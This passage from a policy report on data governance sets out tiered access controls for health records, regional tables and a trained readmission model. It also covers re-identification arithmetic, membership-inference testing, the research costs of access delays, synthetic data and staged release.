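| UK Biobank sale listings | People borrowed accounts and exported records that nobody checked | People, settings, outputs |
| Foresight | Doctors questioned whether the project fitted the agreed purpose | Projects |
| Chinese police video | Police used the technology against unrest | Projects |
| Karnataka land records | Developers searched for weak claims to land | Projects |

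No single control would have prevented all of these. Output checking, for example, would not have settled the argument about Foresight's purpose.

*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that the Five Safes framework has no objective standard of safety, encourages box-ticking, and assesses risk at a single moment even though risk changes. Green and Ritchie answer that the five parts are scales, not pass marks. They also think a precise risk score would be spurious because it would depend on guesses about an attacker's motives, resources and knowledge. They accept that organisations can misuse the framework, and call one British public body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

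Green and Ritchie are probably right about scores, but the critics have a good point about time, since the risk from old copies of the Medicare file is growing. UK Biobank's unchecked exports show that box-ticking is a real danger too. An agency using the framework should therefore test its controls and decide in advance what would make it reconsider a release.

### Four tiers for datasets

A hypothetical health ministry holds records of 12 million hospital stays by 3 million patients over ten years, tables of admissions for 20 regions, and a model, trained on the records, that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Researchers have asked for all three.

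The ministry should first decide whether the proposed use is acceptable. Green and Ritchie describe a proposal to make this a "red line", so that other safeguards don't matter if a project has no ethical basis. That seems right, because software for suppressing protest would have been just as harmful if it had been built on a secure computer.

If the use is acceptable, the ministry can choose a tier. The scheme below adds a tier for data that outsiders can't use to Green and Ritchie's three versions of a dataset. The entry tests and the conditions for moving between tiers are inferences from the nine cases. For dual-use data, the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels offer a more specific test, based on what a model could learn from it.

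| Tier | Entry test | Main controls | Remaining risk | When to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | Outsiders could not single people out or gain a dangerous ability, even with other public data | Less detail; an attack test before publication | Later data may expose people, and copies are permanent | Restrict future editions if someone finds a working attack |
| Licensed download | An attack would work on few people and reveal little that is sensitive | Identity checks, a signed agreement, reduced detail | Careless uploads; copies that users never delete | Open it if outside testers can't identify anyone; move future use to a secure research environment after a leak |
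| Secure research environment | Research needs details that make people findable or could help someone cause serious harm | Project review, user training, output checking | Borrowed accounts, photographed screens, gradual changes of purpose | Release a simpler extract if it passes a less strict test; suspend access if the controls fail |
| No outside access | The outside use is unacceptable, or the agency can't yet run the necessary controls | Staff access only; a public description of the data | Misuse by staff; lost research | Admit users once the purpose is acceptable and the controls work |

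An agency that wants to restrict a dataset should have to describe the attack or misuse it fears. Otherwise, cautious officials could require an application for almost everything, including data as harmless as Landsat images.

For the hospital records, the ministry might fear a former partner who knows a patient's sex, year of birth, region and two admission dates. With 80 possible birth years, there are 2 × 80 × 20 = 3,200 combinations of sex, birth year and region, so about 940 patients share each one. Suppose every patient had four stays, spread evenly over the ten years. The expected number of other patients admitted on both dates is then about

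940 × (4 × 3) / 3,650² ≈ 0.0008.

More than 99.9% of patients would therefore be unique in the data. If the ministry released only the month of each stay, about 46% would still be unique. Releasing only the quarter would reduce that to about 0.1%, but someone who knew of three stays could single out about 70% of patients. Patients with long medical histories are often both the most useful to researchers and the hardest to protect.

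The records therefore belong in a secure research environment. A simpler extract could qualify as a licensed download if it had one stay per patient, only the year of admission and no rare diagnoses. Researchers couldn't use it to follow an illness over time, but it might be enough to train a model that estimates the length of a hospital stay.

The ministry can release the regional tables openly if they give yearly counts for large groups. If it updated them every month, it would need to use broader groups or add random noise. Suppose the running total of women in their thirties admitted with HIV in one region is 41 in May and 42 in June. The difference shows that one such woman was admitted in June, and a neighbour might recognise her. A yearly table would have hidden her among the other patients.

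### Four tiers for models

The readmission model needs a separate decision about access, because its file might reveal almost nothing about the patients or might contain some of their records. Until someone has tested it, the safest rule is to protect it as strictly as its training data. NIH takes a similar approach to models trained on its controlled-access genomic data.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets a more detailed test. Researchers may not share a trained model if it could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic), or otherwise substitute for the data. The test is useful, but researchers apply it to their own models and have an interest in passing them. It also seems to rule out sharing any model that generates realistic patient histories, even if the model hasn't memorised any participant's records.

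The scheme for models draws on two other frameworks. Carter and Butchello's proposal for biological models separates access to the full model from access through a hosted service. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI projects by how likely an attack is and how serious a leak would be. The particular tests and conditions here are again inferences.

| Tier | Entry test | Main controls | Remaining risk | When to move |
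| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | Tests find no meaningful leak, and retraining would add little danger beyond existing public models | Review of training data; independent attacks before release | New attacks, misuse, and later opt-outs that can't reach the copies | Restrict the next version if a new attack works |
| Weights for approved users | Any likely leak is minor, and users need to inspect or retrain the model | Identity checks, a signed agreement, secure storage | One leaked copy amounts to open weights | Publish after further tests; stop sending copies if one leaks |
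| Queries only | Users need predictions, but the weights could expose records or enable serious misuse | User checks, query limits, logs, less precise answers | Attacks through repeated queries; dependence on the operator | Share weights if tests find little risk; close the service if queries reveal records |
| Use only inside a secure research environment | The model can reproduce records, or nobody has tested it | The same controls as for the training data | Misuse by approved users; unsafe exports | Offer queries after the model passes attack tests |

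As with Foresight, querying the model would suit hospitals and a secure research environment would suit researchers, so the ministry can offer both.

### Testing the ministry's model

Ordinary output checking won't work for most AI models. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues point out in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that nobody can check millions of parameters by hand. They also explain that the type of model matters, because the coefficients of an ordinary regression are normally safe to publish, but a support vector machine (a method for sorting records into classes) stores some of its training records in the model itself.

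Free software can do part of the checking. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe a set of tools called SACRO-ML. For the ministry, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the software compares the researcher's settings with limits that the ministry has chosen. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and a common default setting allows a group of one. The software warns the researcher about this.
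2. After training, it runs membership inference attacks. One version gives the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, to estimate the worst case.
3. It then hides one fact in each record, such as a diagnosis, and measures how often the model lets an attacker fill it in correctly.
4. It writes a report for the staff who decide whether the model can leave.

The result of the third step is a ratio:

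attribute risk ratio = share of training records completed correctly / share of unseen records completed correctly

If the attack works on 12% of training patients and 10% of patients outside the training data, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about its training patients beyond general medical patterns, though a small excess could be chance. An average can also hide a serious leak about a few people, so Smith and colleagues stress the risk to individual records.

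The software can't determine how much leakage is acceptable. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson held workshops with researchers, data owners and the public to develop the risk assessment in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*. The ministry could hold similar workshops to set its limit, ideally before it sees the results for its own model.

Some organisations avoid the problem by prohibiting the transfer of models. UK LLC, a secure research environment for long-running British health studies, does not let researchers bring AI models in or take them out, although its May 2026 policy is under review. Such a ban is easy to enforce, but it hinders other laboratories in much the same way as NIH's rule.

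Suppose the ministry's model is a large neural network with a ratio of 1.2. Hospitals should get predictions through a query service, and approved researchers should be able to examine the weights inside the secure research environment. The three decisions are then as follows.

| What the ministry holds | Tier | Deciding fact | What would change the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital records | Secure research environment | Two admission dates single out almost every patient | One stay per patient, with only the year and no rare diagnoses, could be a licensed download |
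| Regional tables | Open release | They give yearly counts for large groups | Monthly updates or small areas would require broader groups or noise |
| Readmission model | Queries for hospitals; weights inside the secure research environment for researchers | Tests suggest that it leaks some training data | An ordinary regression with 40 coefficients could probably go on open release |

A different kind of model could also lead to a stricter decision. For models that store training records, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends either anonymising the training data or allowing only controlled queries by trusted users. Support vector machines store such records, so if the ministry had used one, it should not send the weights even to approved researchers. Training the neural network with differential privacy, under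 a strict limit on privacy loss, could justify more access.

### What controlled access costs

Access controls can delay research by years. In *The road to hell winds on*, Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026) describe their attempt to link five national datasets for a study of congenital heart disease in England. They had to prepare 39 documents, totalling 345 pages, for 11 regulators. The last dataset arrived two and a half years after the study began, and the data charges reached £55,650.

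The researchers expected a second study to be easier because it reused the linked data, but they had to start the approval process again. Permission to reuse data they already held took 22 months, and the additional datasets took another 18. One dataset they later requested arrived with a month of funding left.

This is one team's experience, and the pandemic caused some of the delay. In a third study, the team received its main NHS England data in just under a year. But HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024) reports that scientists often wait months or years for health data.

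Official figures can make the process look much faster than it is. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service* reports that one of its advisory groups decided 99% of applications within its 60-day target in 2024. But a project may need approval from many bodies. If 11 of them each took 60 days, one after another, the applicant would wait nearly 22 months even though every body had met its target. The ministry should instead measure the time from the first application to the day researchers can use the data.

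There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants these British bodies reject, and such figures would leave out people who never apply. In the United States, researchers have traditionally had to visit a secure data centre to use confidential census records. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) reports one administrator saying that an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from ever applying.

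The same study found that established researchers use these records more. Of the papers based on them, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38% of other papers. The gap remained after adjusting for field and seniority. Some of it may still reflect who wants to do this kind of work, and the figures end in 2019, before remote access expanded. But these restricted records don't seem to have brought in many newcomers the way free Landsat images did.

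Better access can help research a lot. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compares economists at universities where a secure data centre opened with similar economists elsewhere. A centre on campus more than doubled the use of confidential data, but the increase was only about one paper per 170 researcher-years. Economists at universities with a centre also published about 18% more papers in leading journals. Some of that gain came from economists who never used the data themselves but learned from research based on it.

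The American centres cost over $7 million a year to run, not counting set-up or rent. Nagaraj and Tranchero conclude that opening more would be worthwhile. They also find that distance is a bigger obstacle for researchers at less prestigious universities, so remote access would probably help them most.

AI researchers may face high computing charges too. *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness* says that most regional NHS environments lack the processors that modern AI work needs. Where these processors are available, they cost four to ten times as much as equivalent capacity elsewhere, according to the paper. It is a position paper, not an audit, but even a fourfold price could exclude a small laboratory.

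Besides preventing leaks, controls increase public support. A UK government policy paper cites a survey in which 86% of people were more comfortable with researchers using secure environments than with organisations sharing copies of the data. The government was promoting these environments, so the survey isn't neutral evidence, but it fits with the damage opt-outs have done to earlier English data programmes.

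### Faster review

The easiest way to save time would be to remove repeated paperwork. Taylor and colleagues had to give the same information on several forms, and each approval for a minor change, such as adding a researcher, took one to four months. The ministry could accept one application for all its reviewers and let an accredited researcher join an approved project within days. It could also approve a project for its full length instead of requiring yearly renewal.

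The ministry should not rush through a real change of purpose, like the one doctors saw in Foresight. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* recommends that ethics and governance applications include information about the risks of AI training. The ministry could ask all applicants whether they plan to train a model and take it away, and send applications from those who do to a specialist.

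Small research groups may also need lower fees and some free computing time. The ministry should publish its waiting times and rejection rates by type of institution, which would show whether these measures help. An outside appeal, like the one in the pathogen data proposal, would let rejected applicants challenge a poor decision.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They can let researchers start work before they have permission to see the originals. The usual method has four steps:

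1. The agency trains a model, called a generator, on its real records.
2. The generator produces invented patients with similar characteristics.
3. A researcher uses these patients to write and test an analysis.
4. The agency runs the finished analysis on the real records, checks the results and releases them.

The last step is called validation, and Bailie and Gong describe how the US Census Bureau offered it for a synthetic file based on income surveys, tax records and social security records. Researchers still needed the Bureau's permission to use the synthetic file, and the university server that hosted it closed in September 2022. Synthetic data can shorten a project, but they don't remove the need for review or long-term funding.

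Validation can catch a false result, but it won't reveal a real effect that the researcher never thought to look for. Suppose a drug causes kidney failure in 30 patients who share a rare condition. The synthetic data generator may reproduce how common the drug, the condition and kidney failure are, but miss the connection between them. A researcher exploring the synthetic records would see nothing unusual and have no reason to ask for a check. Synthetic data are therefore better for developing an analysis than for discovering rare effects or training a final medical model.

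Synthetic records can also leak private information, because a generator may memorise real patients' records and produce near copies. Clifton and colleagues call for outside checks that nobody can reconstruct the originals from the synthetic records, and that the synthetic records remain accurate for other kinds of analysis. Until a generator has passed such checks, it is reasonable to treat realistic synthetic records like real ones, as UK Biobank has decided to do.

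The ministry could publish a crude synthetic file that has the right column names and formats but matches the real data only in its overall averages. Students could practise on it, and applicants could use it to write code. A more realistic version should be a licensed download with validation, because the detailed patterns that make it useful may also expose someone.

Differential privacy can limit the leakage. *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2025) notes that Israel's health ministry has used it to publish a registry of births. The 2026 noise ban leaves the US Census Bureau less free to try such methods.

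### Staged release

An agency can also start with tight controls and loosen them as evidence comes in. The ministry could keep its model inside the secure research environment for three months while independent experts attack it. If they found no serious leak, hospitals could use the query service for the next six months. The ministry would then review the query logs, repeat the tests with any new methods, and decide whether to give approved researchers the weights. It should consider open weights last, because that is the only step it can't undo.

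Each stage needs a deadline and a specified test result that would allow the next stage. Without them, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. NIH's "pause" on sharing genome models, for example, still seems to be in force.

The ministry should also record why it chose each tier. Cummings and colleagues want American agencies to write a report each time they decide whether to use privacy-protecting technology, and similar reports would help with access decisions generally. If Australia's health department had written down its reasons, it might have noticed that its earlier expert review did not cover open release.

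Staged release works best when a delay of a few months does little harm. During an epidemic, doctors and researchers might need regional counts every day, including counts small enough to identify someone. The ministry should decide beforehand which figures it would publish in an emergency, how it would protect small groups, and when it would return to yearly tables.
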